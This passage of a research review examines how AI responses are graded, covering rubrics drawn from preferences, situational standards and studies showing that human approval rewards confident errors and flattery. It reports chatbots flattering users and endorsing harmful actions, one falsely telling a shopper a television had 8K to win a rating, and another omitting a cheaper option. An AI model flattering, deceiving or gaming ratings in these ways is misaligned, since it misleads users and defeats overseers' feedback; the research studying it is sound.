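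OpenRubrics extracts criteria from existing preferences instead. A language model receives a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and writes criteria that explain the difference. In one example, the task is to write the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". From this pair, the model derives a hard rule, that the response must put the sentence in the negative, and broader principles, such as keeping the sentence's grammatical structure. The model then judges the pair again using the rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong choice.

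They used the surviving rubrics to train a rubric writer and a judge, both with 8 billion parameters. Together the two averaged 70.1% on the same ten sets, compared with 57.7% for the underlying model without the training. For the science and medical questions, however, reward models rather than people ranked the responses, so the rubrics there explain the choices of a model that was itself imitating human choices.

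In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) used Argo, a method from OpenAI, to find out what their reward models had learned. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses. A rubric scores higher when the judge's preferences match the reward model's more closely, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring rubrics. Early rubrics for one reward model had elaborate rules, such as capping the overall score at 4 if a response ignored a literal format requirement. Later rubrics dropped most of the caps and weights, let the judge decide how to combine the criteria, and matched the reward model better.

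Sodhi and colleagues applied Argo to reward models for two populations. The first resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and its learned rubric described concrete output such as code or lists as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and confirming their view in a confident tone. The second population was experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies, and its rubric penalised invented details and excessive validation. The two groups also judged different prompts and responses, so taste alone doesn't explain the contrast.

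A rubric learned from approval can inherit approval's faults, and Argo's objective makes that likely. If users prefer to hear that they are right, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and a rubric that doesn't reward agreement will match the reward model less often. The filter in OpenRubrics can have a similar effect. If someone preferred a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, the filter would discard a rubric that rewards correctness and keep one that rewards fluency. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying data and models.

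Extracting a rubric from a reward model puts the model's faults in writing. When Sodhi and colleagues ran Argo on a reward model for web pages, the extracted rubric put layout and content above working features, which explained why the reward model had preferred a page with broken buttons. A developer can delete a line from such a rubric or raise the weight on accuracy, but can't edit a bias inside a reward model this way. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably such an edit would improve a model trained on the rubric. They propose training against edited rubrics and measuring whether the targeted behaviour changes without new faults appearing.

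## The case for judging a response by what the situation calls for

A developer who extracts a rubric from people's choices and then raises its weight on accuracy must believe that the rubric is wrong in some way. Because the rubric faithfully reflects those choices, the belief must rest on some other standard. Some researchers argue that this standard is the situation itself. Whether a response is good depends on the responder's role, their relationship with the person asking, their culture and the moment. On this view, approval and written criteria are both evidence of what the situation calls for, and either can mislead.

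### Three kinds of context

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) sets out how people know what to do and say in different settings. Two of the three kinds of context it distinguishes are the situation, and identity and role. The situation includes the state people are in, so it may be wrong to raise a difficult topic with someone who is frightened or in pain. Identity and role matter when a man jokes about his own father's faults, because a friend who agrees too heartily oversteps.

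The third is culture, which they illustrate with a story from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha is stranded overnight in Dallas and calls an old college friend without hesitating. If she had been stranded in Tokyo, where she knows a former exchange student equally well, she would have hesitated because she wouldn't know whether he would welcome an unexpected call or be offended if she didn't call.

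Leibo and colleagues trace these standards to social pressure. They define a sanction as any expression of social approval or disapproval, and say a behaviour becomes a norm when people across a community conventionally encourage it or discourage its opposite. People can state some norms as rules, but others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Nobody can give the exact distance, but people notice when a stranger gets it wrong. This limits rubrics, because an author can write down only the norms she can put into words.

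The same words can also be appropriate in one app and inappropriate in another. Leibo and colleagues imagine a phone with two apps, one for technical support and one for writing comedy, that run on the same language model. A user who opens the comedy app has accepted jokes that would be out of place in the support app. They conclude that a single standard would produce a bland model that pleases nobody, and would rather let communities customise their own.

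Appropriate behavior is not necessarily good. Leibo and colleagues point out that many societies once considered slavery appropriate. In a community where nobody contradicts an elder, it might be appropriate to stay silent while an elder takes the wrong dose of a medicine, but silence would not fit the facts or the stakes. The theory explains where standards come from and why they vary, but not which ones an assistant should follow.

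### Preferences as evidence, not as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach. Its adherents model people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and consider this rational. They therefore think an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences, or some combination of many people's.

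The central criticism is that preferences come from values and reasons, and change when those do. The tenant with the broken boiler prefers the friendly letter because she wants her lease renewed. If she learns that the landlord has already decided to sell, she may prefer the firm one. A preferentist can answer that the assistant should serve the preference she would have if fully informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but people's preferences also drift, or adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings. In those cases neither the old preference nor the new one is better informed, so choosing between them requires a standard other than preference.

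They also doubt that a single number can represent what people value. Suppose someone can't decide between a job near their ageing parents and a better job abroad. Giving the two options equal scores, $r_A = r_B$, treats the person as indifferent, so any small improvement $\varepsilon$ to the first job should decide it, because $r_A + \varepsilon > r_B$. But an extra £100 a year would not decide it for most people, because they have no common scale on which to compare the jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think single scores are reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against quality. With a hard choice, a good assistant would help the person decide without pretending to know which option is best.

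They propose that developers align AI systems with standards suited to each system's social role. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the user wants, respects the user's deeper values as well as the immediate request, and doesn't manipulate those values. A good assistant also considers other people, so it could refuse to invent a sick child to hurry the landlord.

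On this account, developers who use RLHF have misdescribed what they do. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's responses were judging whether a response was helpful, truthful and harmless, not saying what they would enjoy as users, and a model could learn those standards from their choices. This explains how training on approval can work even if approval isn't the goal. The account also changes what to do when raters disagree. If most raters fail to notice that a joke demeans a minority, averaging their verdicts will teach the model that the joke is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most directly.

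The proposal leaves it to society to negotiate what a good assistant is, and presents its arguments as a research agenda rather than as decisive proof. A developer who accepts all of it still needs a way to find out what a particular situation calls for.

### Asking people what they would pay attention to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), working with the Meaning Alignment Institute, offer such a method, called Moral Graph Elicitation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want a place that is open for business and intimate, but only intimacy reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

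Each participant begins by choosing one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider when it responds. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about a real choice they have made and what they focused on while making it.

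The program turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. A card for the homework question, "Igniting Curiosity", includes signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide the user towards their passions. It also includes moments when the user's eyes light up, which a text chatbot can't see. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ. The program then merges cards that express the same value.

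Next, participants compare cards by reading three stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who each move from one value to another. For example, a parent who wanted to instil discipline might come to see that curiosity is a better route to the same sense of achievement. Participants then say whether each person became wiser, which here means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old value in that context.

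If a majority agree, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and labels it with the context. The cards and arrows form the "moral graph". Klingefjord and colleagues find the top value for each context with PageRank, a formula devised to rank web pages. Suppose one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A. By a simple count, A and D tie with one vote each. PageRank passes most of B's score to A, and most of A's to D. With the usual setting of 85%, D gets 47% of the total score, A gets 34% and B gets 18%. This makes sense only if people who put D above A, and A above B, would also put D above B.

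To grade a response, an annotator or a language model would identify the context, look up the top card for that context, and rate how well the response follows the card. They would repeat this at each turn, because a user who begins by asking for advice may later panic. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on these grades for later work.

They tried the method on 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, so participants rarely contradicted one another about which value was wiser. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. An appendix describes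 the same 89% as endorsing the wiser value over their own, which is a stronger claim than the survey question supports.

Experience seemed to carry more weight as the graph grew. In the 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as the program added arrows to the graph, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging because nobody had decided in advance who the experts were. But it is only one value on one question, and it came from only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

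When participants picked wise values for their chosen question from a mixed set, they accepted 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to capture much about a particular situation, which would be a problem for a method built on context. The program had also preselected cards that resembled the participant's own, which may have hidden a difference between the two rates.

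The interviews can also lose important conditions. One participant, who had called abortion murder, received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant objected to encouraging anyone in a false religion and accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the chatbot responded by thanking them for submitting their value.

### Thick models of value

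*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends these ideas to institutions such as markets and regulators. Its authors include people behind both of the previous proposals, so it doesn't provide independent support for them. Its main contribution here is a "thick" model of value, which records why someone holds a value and how it relates to other values and to social life. A preference ordering is thinner because someone who puts career ahead of relationships has the same ordering whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure.

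Edelman and colleagues make a similar complaint about values written as plain text. Suppose an assistant is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving answers. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right. This is a good objection to general rubric criteria. It is weaker against criteria written for a single prompt, which can require an explanation without answers, but someone must first decide that the situation calls for one.

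A thick model restricts what can count as a value without dictating which values people hold, much as a grammar restricts sentences without dictating what people say. Edelman and colleagues describe several possible restrictions. A value might have to be part of living well, arise from dealing with real moral situations, or prove useful across many contexts. It might also have to improve on an earlier value. For example, when honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person may explain when each should take priority. A thoughtful friend would balance the two in roughly this way when talking to the owner whose cat has died. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", and their main worked example is Moral Graph Elicitation.

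### Testing whether models adapt

*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) turns part of this view into a test of whether a model changes its behaviour when the context changes the relevant rule, and keeps it the same when the rule hasn't changed. The test covers honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. The rules on honesty, for example, depend on the profession. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information in the rare case where disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer owes honesty first to the court, even when this goes against the client's interests.

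Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi took the rules from 24 professional and regulatory documents. They then wrote general templates, such as one in which a competent person chooses a worse option, and adapted each to the professions where it made sense. The main set has 107 scenarios: 80 test a profession's default rule, and the rest test exceptions or borderline cases. Twelve models responded to each scenario ten times. Three of those models also judged the responses, without knowing which model had written each one. They gave 1 if the recommended action matched the professional rule, 0.5 if it matched partly or hedged, and 0 if it didn't match. The median of the judges' scores was the response's final score. The judges separately classified the reasons given.

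The models scored 95.9% on average for their actions, but only 46.1% of responses cited the correct professional framework. Most of the others appealed to a general principle or ordinary moral intuition. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cited the correct framework most often, at 76.9%, and Gemma 2 27B least often, at 25.6%. A model can evidently choose the right action without citing the rule that makes it right, and three-quarters of the scenarios required no exception. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore warn against treating the high average as proof that models adapt well.

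A second experiment, with 144 scenarios, supports that warning. Naming the profession or changing the model's role from decision-maker to adviser made little difference. Changing the stakes mattered much more, even though the correct action stayed the same. Average scores were 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. On medical honesty, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 100% at high stakes to 8.8% at low stakes because it often failed to disclose minor matters. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B did worse at high stakes, scoring 30.0% compared with 92.5% at low stakes. Models seem to disclose more when a situation looks serious, whether or not the rule allows it.

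"Appropriate" here means matching a written professional rule, mostly from Britain, the United States or international bodies. No professional in any of the four fields checked the scenarios or the rules drawn from the documents. Some patients might not mind a doctor keeping quiet about a trivial slip, but the test would still count that silence as a failure. The test also leaves out the implicit norms that Leibo and colleagues describe, because it needed documented rules. Some results depend on the judge. On one kind of national-security confidentiality, the combined scores from the three judges showed a gap of 78.3 points between high and low stakes, while GPT-5.6 Luna's scores alone showed almost none. The overall average was steadier, at 93.1% to 96.8% depending on the judge.

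### Whether the view collapses into the other two

Somebody still has to grade the responses, and that seems to require written criteria. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave their judges a coding manual and a correct action for each scenario. A values card is also a list of things to look for. A sceptic could say that these are rubrics with a more elaborate theory behind them.

Defenders of the situational view should concede that grading thousands of responses requires written criteria, but they can still dispute why a criterion should count. "Cites the legal deadline" is a good criterion for the neighbour who is moving out, but a bad one for the tenant who wants to renew her lease. A grader who treats the rubric as the standard must mark down her friendly letter, while one who treats it as evidence of what the situation calls for can drop the criterion on learning about the lease. The moral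 graph allows for some of this because it matches cards to contexts. But letting graders set criteria aside makes grades harder to check, and it doesn't help if nobody told the grader about the lease. So this reply distinguishes the situational view from scoring by rubric but doesn't supply a separate way to produce a score.

Another objection is that much of the evidence for Moral Graph Elicitation is itself a form of approval, since it consists of participants saying that they felt represented and found the result fair. Leibo and colleagues' theory also rests on approval, because norms depend on what communities encourage and discourage.

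The best reply is that endorsing a standard differs from liking a response. A user who enjoys flattery can still agree, on reflection, that an assistant shouldn't flatter. Participants who accepted as fair that their value ranked below someone else's were not simply choosing what pleased them. People's judgements can be evidence for a standard without defining it, just as witnesses' accounts can be evidence of an event without determining what happened.

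This answers the charge of circularity, but the stories may have influenced participants' judgments. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change of value look like a gain in wisdom, and participants judged the change after reading it. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to learn how far a convincing story can sway people. Even without that influence, participants would be endorsing the cards, and a card they endorse can still lead to poor advice. A more direct test would use the cards to grade responses, then compare those grades with the verdicts of people who know the case well, or with what happened after users acted on the advice.

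## Does approval track the quality of a response?

Researchers have tested human approval by comparing people's ratings with a careful check for errors, with a community's verdict on who was at fault in a quarrel, and with whether a shopper bought the right television. Ratings can go wrong because people miss errors, like being agreed with, or don't yet know how things will turn out. These problems need different remedies, since a rater who checks every fact can still enjoy flattery and still won't know the outcome in advance.

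### Errors that raters miss

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested how well overall ratings reflect errors. They had four language models of the time write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and mixed in versions written by people. One group of crowdworkers rated the responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought mattered. Another group checked the same 900 responses for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how many points each kind of error took off the rating, with a formula of the form

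$$\text{rating} \approx b - w_1 e_1 - w_2 e_2 - \dots - w_{10} e_{10}$$

where each $e$ shows whether the response contains that kind of error, and each $w$ is what the error costs. The fitting method sets a weight to zero if that kind of error explains very little. Six of the ten kinds kept a weight. Refusals cost the most, while false statements and misreported details from the prompt cost much less.

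Part of that difference may be statistical. Crowdworkers agreed less about false statements than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and this kind of analysis tends to underestimate the weight of things people identify less reliably. The kinds of error with no weight, such as offensive language, were also very rare, so the result doesn't mean that raters would ignore them.

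A further experiment suggests that people can miss false statements even when they are looking for them. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone. One asked for an authoritative, persuasive response, as if from someone who knew the subject well. Another asked for a cautious, uncertain response, as if from someone who didn't. The crowdworkers saw only the responses, and their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, these were the shares of responses with a false statement:

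| Hidden instruction | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive responses were the most accurate and the cautious ones the least, the reverse of what the researchers found. Crowdworkers reported about one assertive response with a false statement for every 11 that the researchers found, but more than one such cautious response for every two.

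The researchers' own ranking is uncertain. Their 300 checks covered five sets of instructions (two more varied how complex the language was), about 60 for each, and they concede that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

Assertive responses also received slightly higher overall ratings than ordinary ones, and cautious responses received the lowest. Across all the responses, perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. That doesn't establish which causes which, since a response that gets everything right may also sound more confident.

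The experiment is stronger evidence that a confident tone hides errors than that raters dislike well-placed doubt. The cautious instruction made the models act unsure about everything, and it raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead, which any rater would mark down. The experiment didn't test specific doubt that a reader can act on, such as a doctor saying that a rash is probably harmless but that a fever would change that assessment.

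Training on approval may make models sound more confident, but the evidence is limited. Llama 2 13B, the only model in the experiment that had been through full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Command 52B earned similar ratings while sounding less assertive, so better responses don't have to sound more confident.

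They still regard human evaluation as necessary, and they found that overall ratings capture a wide range of errors. When they included a response written for a different prompt, crowdworkers rated it lower than the response next to it more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although a statement about sloe gin is just as true when the question is about televisions. A bad general impression seems to have affected their judgement of the details, so asking people about one quality at a time doesn't fully solve the problem.

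In InstructGPT, training on human rankings went along with less made-up information, so approval is some evidence of truth. It is weaker evidence when errors are hard to see, and a fluent, confident model makes them harder to see.

### People like being agreed with

People may prefer a response that takes their side even if they catch every false statement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studies this in personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. The paper uses the term "social sycophancy" for a model's tendency to affirm the user's actions, views or self-image too readily. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", and the model answers that they did what was right for them.

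They gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the community had decided that they had. The last contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. For each set, Cheng and colleagues calculated

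$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{responses that affirm the action}}{\text{responses that affirm it} + \text{responses that don't}}$$

counting only responses that took an explicit position. The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

The headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' reported excess over that rate was 48%. A relative increase of 48% would put the models at about 58%, while an increase of 48 percentage points would put them at 87%. The chart labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline, which suggests percentage points. The 51% excess on the Reddit posts must be in percentage points, because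 the human baseline there is 0% and a relative increase from zero is undefined. So on the advice requests, the models probably endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the cases where they took a clear position.

The models often didn't take a clear side, so the median model's endorsement rate on the advice requests is based on 885 of the 3,027 responses. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also reports results with the unclear responses counted in several other ways, and the models still endorsed users much more than people did. The Reddit baseline is 0% because the study used only posts where the community blamed the poster.

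### What agreement does to people, and how they rate it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed the poster. They read a response that either took the poster's side or agreed with the community. In one, the response was either warm or machine-like in tone. In the other, participants believed it came from either an AI system or a person.

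In the last experiment, participants chose a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to approve or disapprove of what they had done. The table gives the effect of the agreeable version in each experiment, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the response |
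|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, varying source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People who read or heard a response that agreed with them became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated the response more highly, trusted its source more and were more likely to want to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read the critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one.

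A warm tone did not change how right people felt they were. Participants who believed the advice came from an AI system trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Many described the agreeable responses as objective or fair. Users may therefore fail to discount flattery because they don't recognise it.

The preference for agreement was modest. In the live chat, the agreeable chatbot scored 0.46 points, or about 9%, higher, which implies that the disapproving chatbot still averaged about 5 out of 7. But a small, consistent preference can matter a lot when models are trained on it.

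The live chat is also weaker evidence that people approve of worse responses. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody independently judged who was at fault in them. They instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened. Some participants must have been at least partly in the right, and for them a lower rating of that chatbot was accurate. The imagined disputes are better evidence because the agreeable response contradicted an outside verdict, and people still preferred it, by a larger margin than in the live chat.

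None of the experiments included a neutral response because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read neutral responses as agreement. That is reasonable, but comparing only approval with disapproval doesn't show whether people would prefer flattery to honest advice that is also kind, which is the comparison that matters most to a developer. For example, if someone missed a friend's wedding over an old quarrel, a good response might say that the hurt was understandable and that the friend is still owed an apology.

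### From ratings to training

Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. A letter to *Science* about the study, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on user preferences, but adds that questions of method and interpretation remain. The argument is plausible, but the study's experiments don't test it, because the researchers changed the chatbot's instructions rather than training a model on people's ratings.

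An April 2025 update to GPT-4o comes closer to a direct test. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the updated model praised and agreed with users too readily. The following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

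OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data. But it does show that users can initially approve of a bad update from a major developer, and that expert testers can notice faults that the metrics don't capture. The problem also predated the withdrawn update. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested took the poster's side in the four Reddit disputes used in their experiments.

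### Rating before the outcome

Even an attentive rater who is immune to flattery has to guess what will happen if the user follows the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that the model can exploit this guess because its response influences what the rater expects.

One of their examples concerns a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. Only the chatbot can see these details. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was the cheapest option with 8K, and the customer bought it. Right after the conversation, the customer has good reason to be pleased.

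Liang and colleagues measure the real benefit to the customer with a score they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. C scores 1, and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. If B turns out not to have 8K, it scores −1.

Their remedy is to let the evaluator see what happened before rating the response. Exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice raises practical and ethical problems, so they simulate the outcomes. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. It works like this:

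1. A simulated customer, played by a language model, talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A "world model", another use of a language model, simulates the result, such as whether the television has 8K.
3. The customer learns the result, and only then says which of two shops' chatbots gave the better service.
4. Thousands of these choices train the chatbot, either through a reward model or directly.

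Ordinary training on approval leaves out the second step, so the customer chooses straight after the conversation. The difference can be written as two expected values. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the products, and $U$ the benefit to the customer:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\,[U(s, z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s, z)]$$

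In the first expression, the facts come from $b(z)$, the customer's beliefs, so the chatbot can raise the value by changing those beliefs, for example by claiming that B has 8K. In the second, the facts come from $w$, the world model, which can be wrong but doesn't change with the chatbot's claims. The conversation still affects the second value through $z$, because it influences what the customer buys, but a false claim doesn't make the purchase look better than it was.

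In simulation, one version of Llama 2 trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale rescaled to run from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, meaning its customers would have done better to buy nothing. The version trained with hindsight had a lower rating, 0.41, but a true utility of 0.18. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

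They then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on Llama 3, half with each kind. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
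|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would conclude that the two chatbots were equally good. Liang and colleagues also found that immediate ratings rose and fell with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but had no significant relationship with it for the other chatbot. So approval may track quality reasonably well when the model is honest, and stop tracking it once training has taught the model to win approval by other means. This matches the pattern Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

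Responses in the shopping tasks are unusually easy to judge in hindsight, because each task has a requirement that the product either meets or doesn't, and the customer finds out at once. The participants had spent no money of their own, and there were only ten scenarios. The training data came from a simulated customer. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, but a majority vote doesn't show how much individuals disagreed.

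A model can also exploit hindsight feedback by leaving out options that the user never learns about. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options at $950 and $770 both had them, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and never found out about the cheaper machine, so learning that the $950 one had adjustable racks would give them no reason to complain. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, so the advice was acceptable but not the best.

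### Better raters, later ratings and longer studies

Defenders of approval can accept most of this evidence but argue that it discredits only quick ratings from untrained people. Some evidence supports them. Hosking and colleagues found that when a short checklist directed crowdworkers to specific errors before they gave an overall rating, the rating reflected those errors more closely. The researchers also suggest using a pool of trained, well-paid raters or carefully combining several people's ratings. OpenAI's experience with the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o and the experts whose reward model penalised excessive validation also fits this argument.

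Training raters to check facts is unlikely to be enough to stop them from favouring responses that agree with the user. Using independent raters may not be enough either. In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues asked participants to put themselves in the poster's position, and they gave higher ratings to the response that took the poster's side even though they weren't judging their own behaviour. Developers often ask raters for something similar. Hosking and colleagues, for example, told their crowdworkers to imagine being the user and consider how happy they would be with the response. That wording may bring back the bias that independent raters are supposed to avoid. It might be better to ask whether the response would serve the user well, though none of these studies compared the two instructions.

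Delayed ratings deal more directly with the problem of unknown consequences, but how long to wait depends on the advice. Liang and colleagues give a bound on how much a delayed rating can miss. If later benefits count for less by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step, and the benefit at any one step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then judging two responses only up to step $N$ can misstate the difference between them by at most

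$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

Suppose each step is a week, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the benefit in any week is between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference between two responses is then 10. In the worst case, a rating that covers the first five weeks misses 5.9 of that difference, and one that covers the first 21 weeks misses 1.1. A buyer can see a television's resolution on the first day, but it may take years to find out whether advice about changing careers was right.

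Delayed ratings from real users can also depend heavily on luck, because each user sees only one outcome. A simulation can partly avoid this by running the same advice many times and averaging the results. But the average is only as good as the simulation, and simulating a landlord's reaction is much harder than looking up a television's resolution.

Sycophancy may be the hardest problem for delayed ratings to fix. The shoppers changed their minds because someone told them plainly that they had bought the wrong thing. A user who never apologises to a friend may get no such message, because the friend may stop calling. If the chatbot has convinced the user that they were right, they may take the silence as further proof that the friend was unreasonable, and their later rating may be as mistaken as the first.

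Another reply is that all these experiments were short. The shopping study took about five minutes, and the live chat lasted eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues mostly measured what people intended to do, and intentions formed just after a conversation may fade by the next day. People might also learn to distrust an assistant that always agrees with them, which Cheng and colleagues compare to losing trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. But longer use could equally make things worse if people get used to being told they are right and consult their friends less. The experiments were too short to show which of these happens.

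The age of the models also limits the evidence. Cheng and colleagues tested them between March and August 2025. The newest was GPT-5, and the others included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The endorsement rates may therefore be a poor guide to the assistants people use in late 2026. The findings about people should last longer, because newer models don't change how much people enjoy being told they were right.

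### What would settle the matter

A convincing test would follow real users for months and compare their approval with an independent measure of how well the advice served them. Researchers could train three versions of the same starting model, one on immediate user ratings, one on delayed user ratings, and one on ratings from trained independent raters. They would randomly assign each user to a version and have users bring their own questions. They would record approval just after each response and again weeks later. They would also collect evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, such as whether a repair happened, what a doctor found, or how the other person in a quarrel saw it.

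The analysis should compare responses to similar questions, because users with easy problems tend to be happier and do better whatever the assistant tells them. It should also repeat the comparison at several stages of training. If immediate approval still predicted good outcomes late in training, the worries about errors, flattery and timing would matter much less. If it predicted them at first and then stopped, approval would still be useful for choosing between ordinary models but unsafe as a training target. Delayed ratings might solve the problem for purchases and repairs but not for quarrels, in which case developers would need someone other than the user to judge advice about other people.

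## Can a rubric reward weighing costs, not merely mentioning them?

When a user faces a hard choice, someone judging advice on their behalf should check whether it is honest about what the user would lose. A tradeoff criterion credits a response for stating such a loss or for explaining how it weighed competing considerations. Any assistant can add "you would lose your salary" to a list, but it takes judgement to say whether that loss should change the decision. A judge who marks each criterion as met or not met can check much more easily whether a response states a loss than whether it weighs that loss, so a rubric meant to reward weighing may end up rewarding responses that only list losses.

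### A nurse and three responses

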